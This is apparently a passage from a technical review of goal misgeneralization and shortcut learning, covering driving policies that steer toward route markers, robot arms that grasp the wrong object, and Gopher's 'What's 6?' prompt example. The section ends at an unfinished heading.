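In a more direct test, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and looked at the path the policy planned from there. When given markers, TransFuser and LAV, another leading network, planned paths that bent toward the nearest marker, although the training data contained nothing like these positions. When they steered the car onto a sidewalk, TransFuser and a camera-based network called TCP drove back to the lane. The version of TransFuser that received commands got stuck on the sidewalk. They show individual situations like these but don't report a success rate.

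Simple geometry explains why the rule corrects errors. Suppose the car is 1 m left of the lane center and the next marker is 20 m ahead. A policy that points the car straight at the marker turns about 3 degrees to the right. The offset then shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, to 0.5 m after 10 m and to zero at the marker. An error can therefore grow for about 30 m, rather than over the whole route.

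When the brake-light clone made a mistake, the mistake produced the cue to repeat it, but steering doesn't move a route marker. If the car drifts left, the marker appears further to the right, and steering toward it corrects the drift. Feedback can therefore make a shortcut more reliable in a rollout if the cue is fixed in the world and the car's error changes how the cue appears in the policy's input.

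This kind of recovery depends on an accurate map and on knowing the car's position. The simulated satellite positions were off by about 0.7 m on average, and a filter reduced the error to less than 0.1 m. CARLA's markers are exact, but Jaeger and colleagues say markers on real roads may not be. If an outdated map put a marker in the wrong lane, the same rule would steer the car there.

### Cutting corners

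The rule becomes dangerous when the next marker lies beyond a turn. Suppose the road turns through a right angle, with the car *a* meters before the corner and the marker *b* meters after it. The straight line between them passes the corner at a distance of

ab / √(a² + b²)

If both distances are 15 m, the line passes 10.6 m from the corner, or about three lane widths. Where traffic drives on the right, a left turn along this line crosses the opposing lane, and a right turn crosses the sidewalk.

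Jaeger and colleagues found such errors in both TCP and TransFuser. At night, in a town they had not trained in, both networks planned paths that tilted toward the marker instead of following the street, and they drove into the opposing lane. In a right turn with a distant marker, their planned paths left the road. TransFuser also maps the nearby road as a side task, and its map was quite accurate during one of these failures, so it had detected the road even though its planned path did not follow it.

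The expert doesn't cut corners, so the recordings contain many counterexamples to the rule "steer straight at the marker". The networks evidently don't follow this rule at every turn either, or they would not have completed so much of their routes. They seem to use it as a fallback, following the road in familiar scenes and steering toward the marker in unfamiliar ones.

This reliance is hard to detect in ordinary driving. Counting only steering angles above 1 degree, the team's final network steered to the same side as the marker 92% of the time, and the expert did so 93% of the time. Detecting the shortcut requires situations in which the marker and the right path are in different directions.

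### Why averaging favors the marker

TransFuser divides the area around the car into a grid of 8 by 8 cells and computes a list of features for each cell. The original version then averages the 64 lists into one and plans the path from the result. Averaging preserves the information that a curb is nearby but makes its location hard to recover. The route marker's exact coordinates are added after this step, so the network can get a direction much more easily from the marker than from the road.

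Jaeger and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The accurate road map supports it, because the network produces that map from the grid before the averaging step. They tested the hypothesis by replacing that step with a transformer decoder, which keeps the cells separate, labels each with its position, and lets each point of the planned path use the cells most relevant to it. They then added shifted training images.

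| Version of TransFuser, all with markers | Route completion | Collisions with static objects per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged features | 84% | 1.04 | 39 |
| Transformer decoder | 93% | 0.55 | 43 |
| Transformer decoder and shifted images | 90% | 0.10 | 49 |

Static objects such as poles stood only outside the lanes, so collisions with them indicate how often the car left its lane. These collisions fell by about half with the new decoder and by another factor of five with the shifted images. The driving scores are weaker evidence because they varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs. On Longest6, a set of routes in towns the networks had trained in, static collisions fell from 0.57 to 0.19 per km with the new decoder and to 0.07 with the shifted images. The new decoder also planned a correct path through turns where the averaging version had cut the corner.

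For the shifted images, a second camera recorded the scene from up to 1 m to either side and at an angle of up to 5 degrees. The training label was the path along the lane center, as seen from the camera's new position. No driver had to demonstrate a recovery, because a controller that steers toward this path brings the car back to the lane center. The training covers only errors up to this size, so a car that is 3 m off the path may still depend on the route marker.

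With the decoder, the network still seemed to use the marker. In a version designed to measure this, the network gave the marker 25% of its attention, 16.5 times an equal share among all inputs. Attention weights are only a rough guide to influence.

Preserving more spatial detail can also create new shortcuts. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) gave a planner a much finer grid of 10,000 cells, and it completed 36% of its test routes without an infraction. When they discarded the outer edges and merged the remaining cells into 375, the rate rose to 57%, but with 240 it fell to 41%. The best design in their tests kept the rough layout of the road and discarded much of the detail. Prediction error was nearly the same with 10,000 cells (1.45 m) as with 375 (1.43 m). With the full grid, the planner had attended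 to scattered, distant spots, and Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorized landmarks. This was a different shortcut from steering toward the next marker, because their planner received commands instead of markers.

### Reliance on markers in later CARLA policies

Jaeger and colleagues combined their remedies with other changes in the TransFuser++ network. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that a later version still relied too much on the route markers, despite its transformer decoder. When the marker was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planner no longer produced a sensible path. When the marker was in an adjacent lane, the car steered aggressively toward it and ignored obstacles and other vehicles. This happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor vision is an unlikely cause.

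Nguyen and colleagues blame the way the marker entered the network. TransFuser++ passed its decoder's output through a small recurrent unit that started from the marker's coordinates. At that late stage, the marker could hardly interact with what the network had detected in the scene. When they removed the unit and fed in the marker together with the scene features, the driving score rose from 34.1 to 40.7 on an updated version of Longest6 and from 84.9 to 87.3 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes. Most of the improvement came from routes on which the planned path had previously failed.

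They also thought that a single marker gives too little information about a maneuver such as a lane change. Supplying the previous, current and next markers, and switching to the next one earlier, raised the scores further, to 42.1 and 89.3. However, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) had found that TransFuser++ scored 82 with two markers and 85 with one. Their network still had the recurrent unit, which may be why the second marker didn't help.

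As the changes made the network rely less on markers, route deviations became more common. Steering toward the next marker had caused some failures, but it had also brought cars back to their route after they left it.

Some apparent recoveries come from the controller rather than the network. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a planned path into steering. It computes one angle toward the planned path and another toward the next route marker. It uses the marker's angle if that angle is smaller or if the car is far off its planned path. In some scenarios, the controller overrode the network on more than half of all frames.

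When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this override off, the older driving model UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 on a subset of ten routes, while the score of VAD, a similar network, stayed at about 52. In the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, the planned paths themselves bent toward the marker, so a controller can't be the cause. Anyone who repeats the test on Bench2Drive would have to disable the override first.

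The markers' distance from the car can also differ between training and testing. UniAD and VAD were trained with markers about 5 m ahead of the car, but the benchmark put the markers roughly ten times as far ahead. With the override off, placing the markers at about the training distance raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3.

### Is reaching the marker a goal?

A wrong goal is a more plausible description here than for the stalled car, because the policy reaches the same place by different movements when it is on a sidewalk or in the wrong lane. Following a series of map positions through a city takes skill, and the policies with markers did it without a recorded deviation. The harm at corners also comes from driving accurately toward a point that an observer could have named in advance. Nguyen and colleagues call the policy "goal-fixated" when it steers at a marker in an adjacent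 lane.

The simulator gives the policy the next marker's position relative to the car. If the marker is x meters ahead and y meters to the left, the policy can steer toward it by turning through the angle arctan(y/x). This requires no plan or memory. The formula brings the car back to the marker from any position if the ground between them is clear. Unlike the brake-light clone, the policy does return to a target, but this is not enough to establish that it has a goal, because a thermostat also returns to a target.

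For comparison, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m per second and steered toward the next marker. On the ten routes it scored 48.6, close to UniAD and VAD under the default controller. It completed 20% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 30% for each of the networks. In Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, "turn toward the marker" is a device, and it is about as simple as the goal "reach the marker". The driving recorded so far would therefore do little to favor either explanation.

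A small architectural change weakens the behavior, but this doesn't support the shortcut reading. The change required training a new network, as scattering the coins did in CoinRun, so the result shows only that a different network learned a different rule.

TransFuser++'s speed control is better evidence. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its recurrent unit used the marker only for the planned path, and the network predicted the speed without it. Once the car had left its route, it steered sharply toward the marker, but its speed no longer suited the steering. A policy pursuing the marker as a goal would probably adjust both.

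Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the policy be capable of the intended task. TransFuser's accurate road map suggests that it had the information it needed to follow the street. The light-tuning test here would take the finished network with averaged features and train it briefly on a few turns with distant markers. In a related experiment, Jaeger and colleagues trained the perception layers only to recognize the scene, froze them, and then trained the rest of the network to drive. This version completed 97% of the route, but it used the transformer decoder and received markers, so the result doesn't show what the original network could have learned with light tuning.

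### A detour would separate the two readings

The one-step rule and the goal lead to different behavior when the direct line to the marker is blocked but another way is open. For example, if a barrier blocks the road to the marker and a side street leads around it, the car must first drive away from the marker to reach it. A policy that steers at the marker would head for the barrier or stop in front of it, whereas a policy with the goal of reaching the marker should take the side street.

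The expert's recordings may contain similar detours, so a policy could take the side street in this test by copying them. Researchers could check this by keeping the barrier and moving only the marker. A policy that pursues the marker should then choose a different route. They would also have to confirm that the policy can drive the detour when markers lead along it. Otherwise, failure to take the detour might only mean that the policy lacks the skill.

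Existing work supplies most of the methods. In *PlanT 2.0*, researchers changed one input at a time and plotted the planned path. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the policy still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. Gao and colleagues measured recovery as the share of an offset that remains after a given distance. When they started cars half a meter to one side, 25 m before a junction, a fifth to a half of the offset remained at the junction entry, depending on the model. Repeating this test with the route marker at different distances would show how much the recovery depends on the marker.

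A policy that ignored the markers would also avoid driving at the barrier, so the test must include scenes in which following the marker is right. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise tests both obedience to safe driving instructions and caution about unsafe ones, because the same instruction can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another. SimLingo, a driving model that accepts written instructions, succeeded 83% of the time in tests that did not let it drive, but it completed no lane changes on request when it drove by itself.

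In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built pairs of CARLA routes that differ in only one respect. On some routes, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, and the car should have stopped and waited. All four models that drove well on the ordinary routes had trouble with this. In one scene, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed. The paper attributes such failures to memorized lane-following. However, there was no way around the obstacles and the route markers stayed where they were, so the results can't show whether the markers or a driving habit kept the cars going.

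The most relevant evidence so far comes from the markers in adjacent lanes. A crash on the way would keep the car from reaching the marker, so a policy with that goal should wait for a gap or go around the obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues' policy steered at the marker anyway, as a policy following the one-step rule would. It also steered at markers inside obstacles, but that doesn't show whether it had a goal or a shortcut, because a policy trying to reach such a marker would hit the obstacle too. On this evidence, the policy has learned a shortcut of steering toward a place, and nobody has yet shown that it would find another way there.

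## Robot arms that handle the wrong object skilfully

A robot arm often gets its target in words, and it may reach for the wrong object. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three robot policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The policies had learned the spoon task from one collection of recordings and the Coke task from another.

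These policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. They then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, each labeled with an instruction. In many designs, a separate network called the *action expert* turns the vision-language model's internal representations into movements.

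A common training objective is flow matching, which Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*. Let A be a short sequence of demonstrated movements, ε random noise, and τ a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture

(1 − τ)ε + τA

together with τ, the images, the instruction and the arm's current state, and it learns to predict A − ε by minimizing the squared error. To act, it starts from pure noise and moves step by step in the predicted direction until it has a usable sequence of movements. This is still cloning, so the loss has no term for whether the arm took the right object.

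Suppose that every recording from a given scene shows the same task. The image then determines the instruction, so for an action a, an image o and an instruction l,

p(a | o, l) = p(a | o)

on all the training data. A policy that ignores the instruction can predict the demonstrations as well as one that uses it.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the instruction on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks. Without instructions, the model OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of its attempts, compared with 97.1% with them. The π0.5 model, from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 51.7% instead of 96.9%, and its predecessor π0 completed 18.5% instead of 94.2%. In one suite, however, all ten tasks share a scene, so a model can't tell from the image which one to do. There the three models scored between 3%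 and 10%. A policy that always did the same task would score 10%.

### Three failures behind one success rate

A robot arm can fail in three ways. It may *replay* a memorized movement regardless of what is now where the movement ends, reach for the *wrong object* and handle it competently, or *break down* and complete no recognizable task.

Moving an object helps to tell whether an arm is replaying a motion or reaching for the object. If somebody moves a can that a policy has learned to pick up, a replaying arm closes its gripper where the can used to be, while an arm that is reaching for the can follows it to the new place. In the Coke example, the arms clearly didn't break down, but the example doesn't show whether they would have followed the can.

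### How separate datasets create the shortcut

The policies that picked up the Coke were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its datasets and found that images and instructions vary far less within each one than in the collections used to train vision-language models. They also found that the datasets have little visual overlap. The background can therefore indicate which dataset a scene resembles, and so which few tasks the robot is likely to be doing.

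They formalized this for two datasets of equal weight that share neither tasks nor viewpoints. Let u be something the task depends on, such as the target object, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. If u and v are independent within each dataset, their normalized mutual information in the pooled data is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of u and v in each dataset. A value of 1 means that each variable fully determines the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If each dataset has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from, but not which of its four objects to take, so the policy has a reason to use the instruction.

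Overlap between the datasets weakens the correlation further. The paper gives an upper bound that falls to zero when both datasets contain all the same objects and viewpoints, but the bound can't be right in general, because the frequencies matter too. Suppose both datasets contain the same two objects and two viewpoints, but object 1 and viewpoint 1 each account for 90% of one dataset and 10% of the other. In the pooled data, the target is then object 1 in 82% of the recordings from viewpoint 1, so a policy could still do fairly well by relying on the viewpoint.

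To test the theory, Xing and colleagues trained policies on pairs of LIBERO datasets in which one range of viewpoints always went with one set of object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. Three types of policy, including π0, at first relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. They did better when each dataset had more variety or the two datasets were more alike, except that more varied object positions did not help the one policy that receives no instructions. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, a small model called MiniVLA fell to zero success on the swapped pairings.

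As the data improved, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. A fix can therefore turn skilful handling of the wrong object into a failure to do either task. The success rate would not show this change, because it would be zero in both cases.

On a real arm, the team trained π0 with one object filmed from one camera and a second object filmed from another. With the cameras swapped, the arm succeeded 20% of the time, and it often did the task paired with that camera in training. After the team added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the wrong-task behavior disappeared. Some of this gain may come from having more demonstrations. But adding computer-generated views of the original recordings raised success to 55% without any new demonstrations.

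Most of these failures involved the wrong object or the wrong place. The tests swapped viewpoints but used object positions from the training data, so they can't show whether the arm would have followed an object to a new position.

### Reaching for where the bottle used to be

LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible changes in where objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes after training. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm took the soup. When they moved the target object, the arm went to the old place. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still picked up the salad dressing.

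Grasping at empty air is the clearest sign in any of these studies that an arm is replaying a movement. Picking up the soup is ambiguous, because an arm replaying its movement toward the bottle's place would pick up whatever stood there. When the instruction was replaced with random letters, the arm still did the original task, so the policy was ignoring the instruction, but that alone caused no failure. Zhou and colleagues give examples of these behaviors but don't count how often each occurred.

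The reported success rates are based on 50 attempts per task. In the shared-scene suite, the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA (an earlier model related to OpenVLA-OFT) fell to zero when objects changed position, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. An arm has to find the object in its new place to succeed, so π0.5 was not simply replaying movements in those successful attempts. Its success rate also fell to zero as the objects were moved farther.

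The policies also failed at combinations of tasks that they could do separately. One policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but when told to do both in sequence, it produced fragments of familiar movements. This looks more like a breakdown than a wrong choice of object.

### Competent reaching for the familiar object

Fang and colleagues measured what robot arms do when the instruction names an unfamiliar target in a familiar scene. They kept LIBERO's layouts but wrote 50 new tasks that were feasible in them. They counted how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, how often it touched the object from the scene's training task, and how often the arm completed each task.

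| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the familiar object | Completed the named task | Completed the familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When π0.5 touched the familiar object, it went on to complete the familiar task about 93% of the time, although that was not the task requested. When it touched the named object, it completed the named task only about 43% of the time.

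In these scenes the familiar object stood in its familiar place, so the results in the table don't rule out that the arms were replaying movements from training. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object in one suite. An arm replaying its movements would have kept going to the empty spot. π0.5 touched the named object in 68.5% of attempts, up from 39.3%, and completed the named task in 54.4%, up from 24.4%. In many attempts, the sight of the familiar object had therefore drawn the arm away from the named one. OpenVLA-OFT also improved, but it touched the named object in only 31.9% of attempts, so it may have replayed movements or broken down in many of the rest.

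The team also trained π0.5 on a real arm, with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. The objects' positions changed randomly between trials. One scene had cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and require the same grasp, yet the arm sometimes went for the wrong can. In another scene, the arm had to pick up a cube it had never trained on. It failed in five of ten trials, and in four of those it went for the familiar target. A fixed movement would often have missed because the positions varied, so these trials are the best evidence that an arm can follow the wrong object to a new place, although there were only ten trials per instruction.

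### Separating the grasp from the choice

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate a robot's skill at grasping from its choice of object. In its simulated task, five objects sit on a table and the robot gets an instruction such as "grasp the mug". The researchers varied how predictable the objects' positions were and trained a new policy for each setting, using demonstrations from programs that knew every object's exact position. The results below are for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with 100 test episodes per row. "Near" means the hand ended within 5 cm of the named object.

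| Placement of the objects | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in its own region of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Small regions, object and region paired in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Small regions, pairing new to the policy | 0% | 31% | 2% |

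The table only partly supports Emukpere and colleagues' conclusion that the policies keep their grasping skill but lose the ability to choose the right object. With medium-sized and large regions, the hand nearly always ended near the named object, so the policy usually chose correctly and failed at the grasp. When objects could be anywhere, the arm made smooth, confident-looking movements toward seemingly arbitrary places and rarely grasped anything, which is better described as a breakdown than as intact skill. Even with a single object on the table, and so nothing to choose, a policy trained with random placement grasped it at some point in only 24% of episodes and held it at the end in 15%.

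The last row is the best evidence that the arm handles the wrong object skilfully. During training, each object had appeared in three of the five regions, and in this test it stood in one of the other two. The arm still grasped something in 31 episodes but never ended up holding the named object. It didn't follow an object to a new region, even though it had often reached there for other objects.

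This policy must have used the object's name, since with familiar pairings it ended near the named object every time. With new pairings it did so in only 2% of episodes, whereas picking one of the five objects at random would have given about 20%. Most likely, the policy had learned to associate each name with certain places and went to one of those. The study doesn't report which objects the arm grasped, so this is an inference.

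When objects could be anywhere, more data barely helped. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA's success rate at 1 to 2% and raised the larger π0.5's from 4% to 6%.

### Memorized movements inside the network

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also looked for memorized movements in the networks' internal activity. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them into the action expert at every time step while the policy was given a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding steps that were nearly tied. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. SmolVLA followed the recorded task only 52.1% of the time.

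Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies contain movement programs tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why moving an object by a few centimeters can make them fail. The experiment may not fully support this conclusion, because the inserted activations went into what appear to be the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert. Replacing those at every step comes close to playing back the recorded commands. Any policy must at some point turn "pick up the block" into a movement toward a particular place, so finding coordinates near the output doesn't show that they came from memory.

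Their test on a real arm supports this. They moved an object 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm returned to the old position in all 50 trials and grasped empty air or whichever block was there. Without them, the policy went to the object's new position, so it could follow an object moved at least that far.

The researchers also found that a simple classifier could tell from the late layers' activations, with over 99% accuracy, which type of instruction a model had received, even when the instruction hardly affected the movements. When they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. But one version of SmolVLA depended on the instruction. It failed in all 500 trials without an instruction, on a suite where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time.

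Choosing a task and producing the movement also seem to be partly separate inside these models. Grant and colleagues restored the choice of task without an instruction in four of five models by editing activations in the vision-language part. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not work. Langosco and colleagues saw no such division in classifiers.

Other studies use *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts such features into general ones, shared across many episodes, and memorized ones, tied to particular episodes, objects or short stretches of movement. It sorts them using statistics such as how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays active.

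A feature that appears in few episodes could represent a stored movement or a rarely seen object. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead matches features with events in the robot's behavior, and it warns against assuming that features separate cleanly into meaningful concepts. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, switching off a single feature changed nothing in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Memorized features therefore make replay plausible but don't show that replay caused a particular failure.

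### Scrubbing the visual cue

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested a remedy that makes the visual cue less convenient to use. As in Wen and colleagues' remedy for the copycat problem, they train the policy against an adversary, here a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features. The features keep shifting, so the instruction becomes the steadier guide to the task. The total loss is

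L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error, w sets the strength of the effect, and the gradient of L_task changes sign before it reaches the image features.

The team used Xing and colleagues' setup, with two tasks filmed from very different viewpoints, then swapped the viewpoints. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl's location. The last column below is what remains after subtracting successes and shortcuts.

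| Model | Training | Did the instructed task | Went for the wrong bowl | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Ordinary | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0 | Scrubbed | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| MiniVLA | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | Scrubbed | 26% | 0% | 74% |
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 73% | 0% | 27% |

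Ordinary π0 and ordinary SmolVLA had similarly low success rates, but π0 nearly always went for the wrong bowl and SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA may have chosen the correct bowl and then failed to complete the task. For MiniVLA, scrubbing mostly replaced wrong choices with other failures.

The models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine which of them relied on the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues blocked parts of the network's attention and found that, in the early layers, images pull the planned movement toward the wrong task. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to pull it back. In the models that rely on the shortcut, this correction is weak or even works in the wrong direction. Scrubbing makes the policy depend less on the cue but doesn't erase it, since a classifier can still recover the task from the image features.

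A variant of SmolVLA learned to place a cup on the left or right with a real two-armed robot. During training, the cup's color and a towel in the background always matched the side. When these cues conflicted with the instruction, the model followed the cues in every trial before scrubbing and the instruction in every trial afterward.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the team chose w partly by its effect on the swapped trials. With π0.5 in LIBERO, one of three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. The tests also can't distinguish replaying a learned motion from reaching for the wrong object, because the wrong bowl stood where the policy had learned to find the right one.

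### Retraining the link between vision and action

Lin and colleagues changed how the action expert learns. In the first stage, it gets no images and learns to produce each short movement from the instruction, the arm's state, and the position and orientation the hand should have when the movement ends. In the second stage, it gets image information only through 100 learned vectors, which must also predict that final position and orientation. This is meant to preserve the spatial information the arm needs while limiting the action expert's access to incidental details.

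The method raised average success on LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered LIBERO scenes, by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points across four models. In scenes where the layout of the objects had changed, it raised success from 64.0% to 73.1% for π0.5 and from 55.9% to 71.6% for MolmoAct2. Without it, both policies still succeeded more than half the time in these scenes, whereas policies tested on LIBERO-PRO failed almost completely, though the two benchmarks change the scenes in different ways.

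The success rates don't show how the arms failed, but one comparison of trajectories gives some evidence. When the instructed goal changed and the scene stayed the same, the ordinary policy continued toward the old goal, while the retrained one turned toward the new goal. The ordinary policy pursued the wrong target rather than breaking down, but it might have been replaying a movement, since the old target hadn't moved. On reworded instructions, π0.5 gained 19 points with the new method, while MolmoAct2 lost 2.

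### Wrong goal or neglected instruction?

Of the three failures, the serious candidate for goal misgeneralization is an arm that competently handles the wrong object, as π0.5 did in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Closing the gripper on empty air and breaking down don't qualify, because neither accomplishes a non-trivial task.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the arm to be capable of the task it was supposed to do. An arm that can pick up one soft-drink can has the movements it needs to pick up the others, which nearly settles whether it is capable. In simulation, removing the familiar object more than doubled π0.5's success at the named task without further training, so the model already had the skill in many of the attempts that had failed.

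Another of Fang and colleagues' experiments points the same way. They ran π0.5 with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference between the two resulting movements:

a = a₀ + 1.5 · (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement without the instruction and a₁ is the movement with it. With no change to the network's weights, the share of attempts in which the arm touched the named object rose from 30.8% to 40.5%, and completions rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. They point out that this method can't create a skill the policy lacks. The modest gain in completions suggests that some skill was missing.

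Adding a few demonstrations to the training data also helped. On four alternative tasks with the real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials without demonstrations of them, and in 22 of 40 with two demonstrations of each. But the demonstrations were part of the original fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an already fine-tuned policy would learn the tasks.

To fit the definition, the behavior must also serve some other goal well. One reasonable candidate is "do the task that belongs to this scene", which takes skill, unlike "stay still". When given conflicting instructions, π0.5 completed the familiar task in 60.9% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 78.6%. These rates are high but not close to optimal, so the models fit the definition in many attempts but not consistently.

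The instruction influences the arm, but the sight of the familiar object usually outweighs it. If the instruction had no effect, removing the familiar object would not have made π0.5 so much more likely to follow it. A simpler explanation is that the policy ignores one input, as a classifier ignores the tumor beside a ruler, and acts on the rest. This would explain why the target is wrong, but not why removing the familiar object helps. It also doesn't predict what the arm will do when the wrong object moves, whereas the goal of picking up that object does.

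The two descriptions are compatible, because the policy chooses its target by a shortcut and can then look as if it is pursuing a goal. For the real-arm trials with varied positions, "goal misgeneralization" is a defensible label under Shah and colleagues' definition. The label is premature for most of the simulated cases, because the familiar object stayed where it had always been.

Even in the real-arm trials, a simple rule such as "move the hand toward the familiar can and close the gripper" could explain the behavior, since it would lead the arm to the can even in a new place. Researchers could adapt the detour test for route markers to check this. After confirming that the arm can recover when the instruction names the can, they could block the direct path to the can, move the can during the reach or make it slip from the gripper. An arm pursuing the can should try again or find another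 way to reach it.

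## Language models that learn from demonstrations

Most vision-language-action models start from a network that has already learned to predict text, and that network is itself a clone. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) sets out the correspondence. The state is the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and each action simply adds its token to the text. The experts are the people who wrote the training text. For a prompt x followed by tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, training maximizes

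Σₕ log π(aₕ | x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁)

over all the training texts, which is the same as minimizing the log loss. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies this objective to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers, so it is cloning too. Reinforcement learning, which companies usually add afterwards, is not cloning, because the model then learns from scores for its own answers.

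During training, the model continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates these two phases because a fault can arise in either. Errors can compound while the model generates text, as they do when a cloned policy drives a car. Training may also have failed to teach the model how to plan an answer, and more careful generation wouldn't fix that.

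Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log-loss cloning also covers generated text, so they expect that errors accumulate in practice because of the network design, the data or the optimization, rather than next-token prediction itself. The guarantee concerns how closely a model matches its experts, but it doesn't determine which rule the model learns when several fit its examples.

### "What's 6?"

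Shah and colleagues' main example of goal misgeneralization without reinforcement learning, from 2022, uses Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The system asks the user for the value of any unknown variable and gives the result once it has all the values. The prompt then gave ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables, so the computer always asked two questions before answering.

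The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. It generally asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. The description at the top of the prompt allowed for "zero or more unknown variables", but the examples evidently had more influence on the model's output.

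Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of querying the user at least once before giving an answer. Gopher may instead have copied a surface pattern, since the computer's first reply is a question in all ten examples and Gopher also opened with one. It didn't copy the whole sequence of two questions and an answer, because it adjusted the number of questions when there were one or three unknowns. But a short rule, "start with a question, then keep asking as long as an unknown remains", would still produce all of this behavior.

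In these tests, the model would give the same replies whether it was pursuing the goal or following the rule. It is also hard to think of a test that would distinguish the two, because the supposed goal is a single act that the model can always perform immediately. Testers therefore can't block the act to see whether the model would find another way to achieve the goal.

The ten dialogues were in Gopher's prompt, and its weights stayed fixed while it imitated them. Engineers had earlier trained it to imitate the writing in its pretraining data. "What's 6?" may have been a reasonable prediction of how the document would continue, since every earlier dialogue began with a question of that form.

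Gopher clearly remained competent, although it got some sums wrong even when it asked the right questions. "Ask a question, then compute" is a non-trivial task only because of the arithmetic, which the intended task also requires, and the part that differs is trivial. Shah and colleagues count rewriting a prompt as tuning, so adding one example without unknowns would be an easy way to test light tuning. Gopher could probably have passed this test, since it added 6 and 2 correctly once the user repeated a number it already had. The case arguably fits their definition, but "habit" describes the behavior just as well.

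### Guessing what the expert knew

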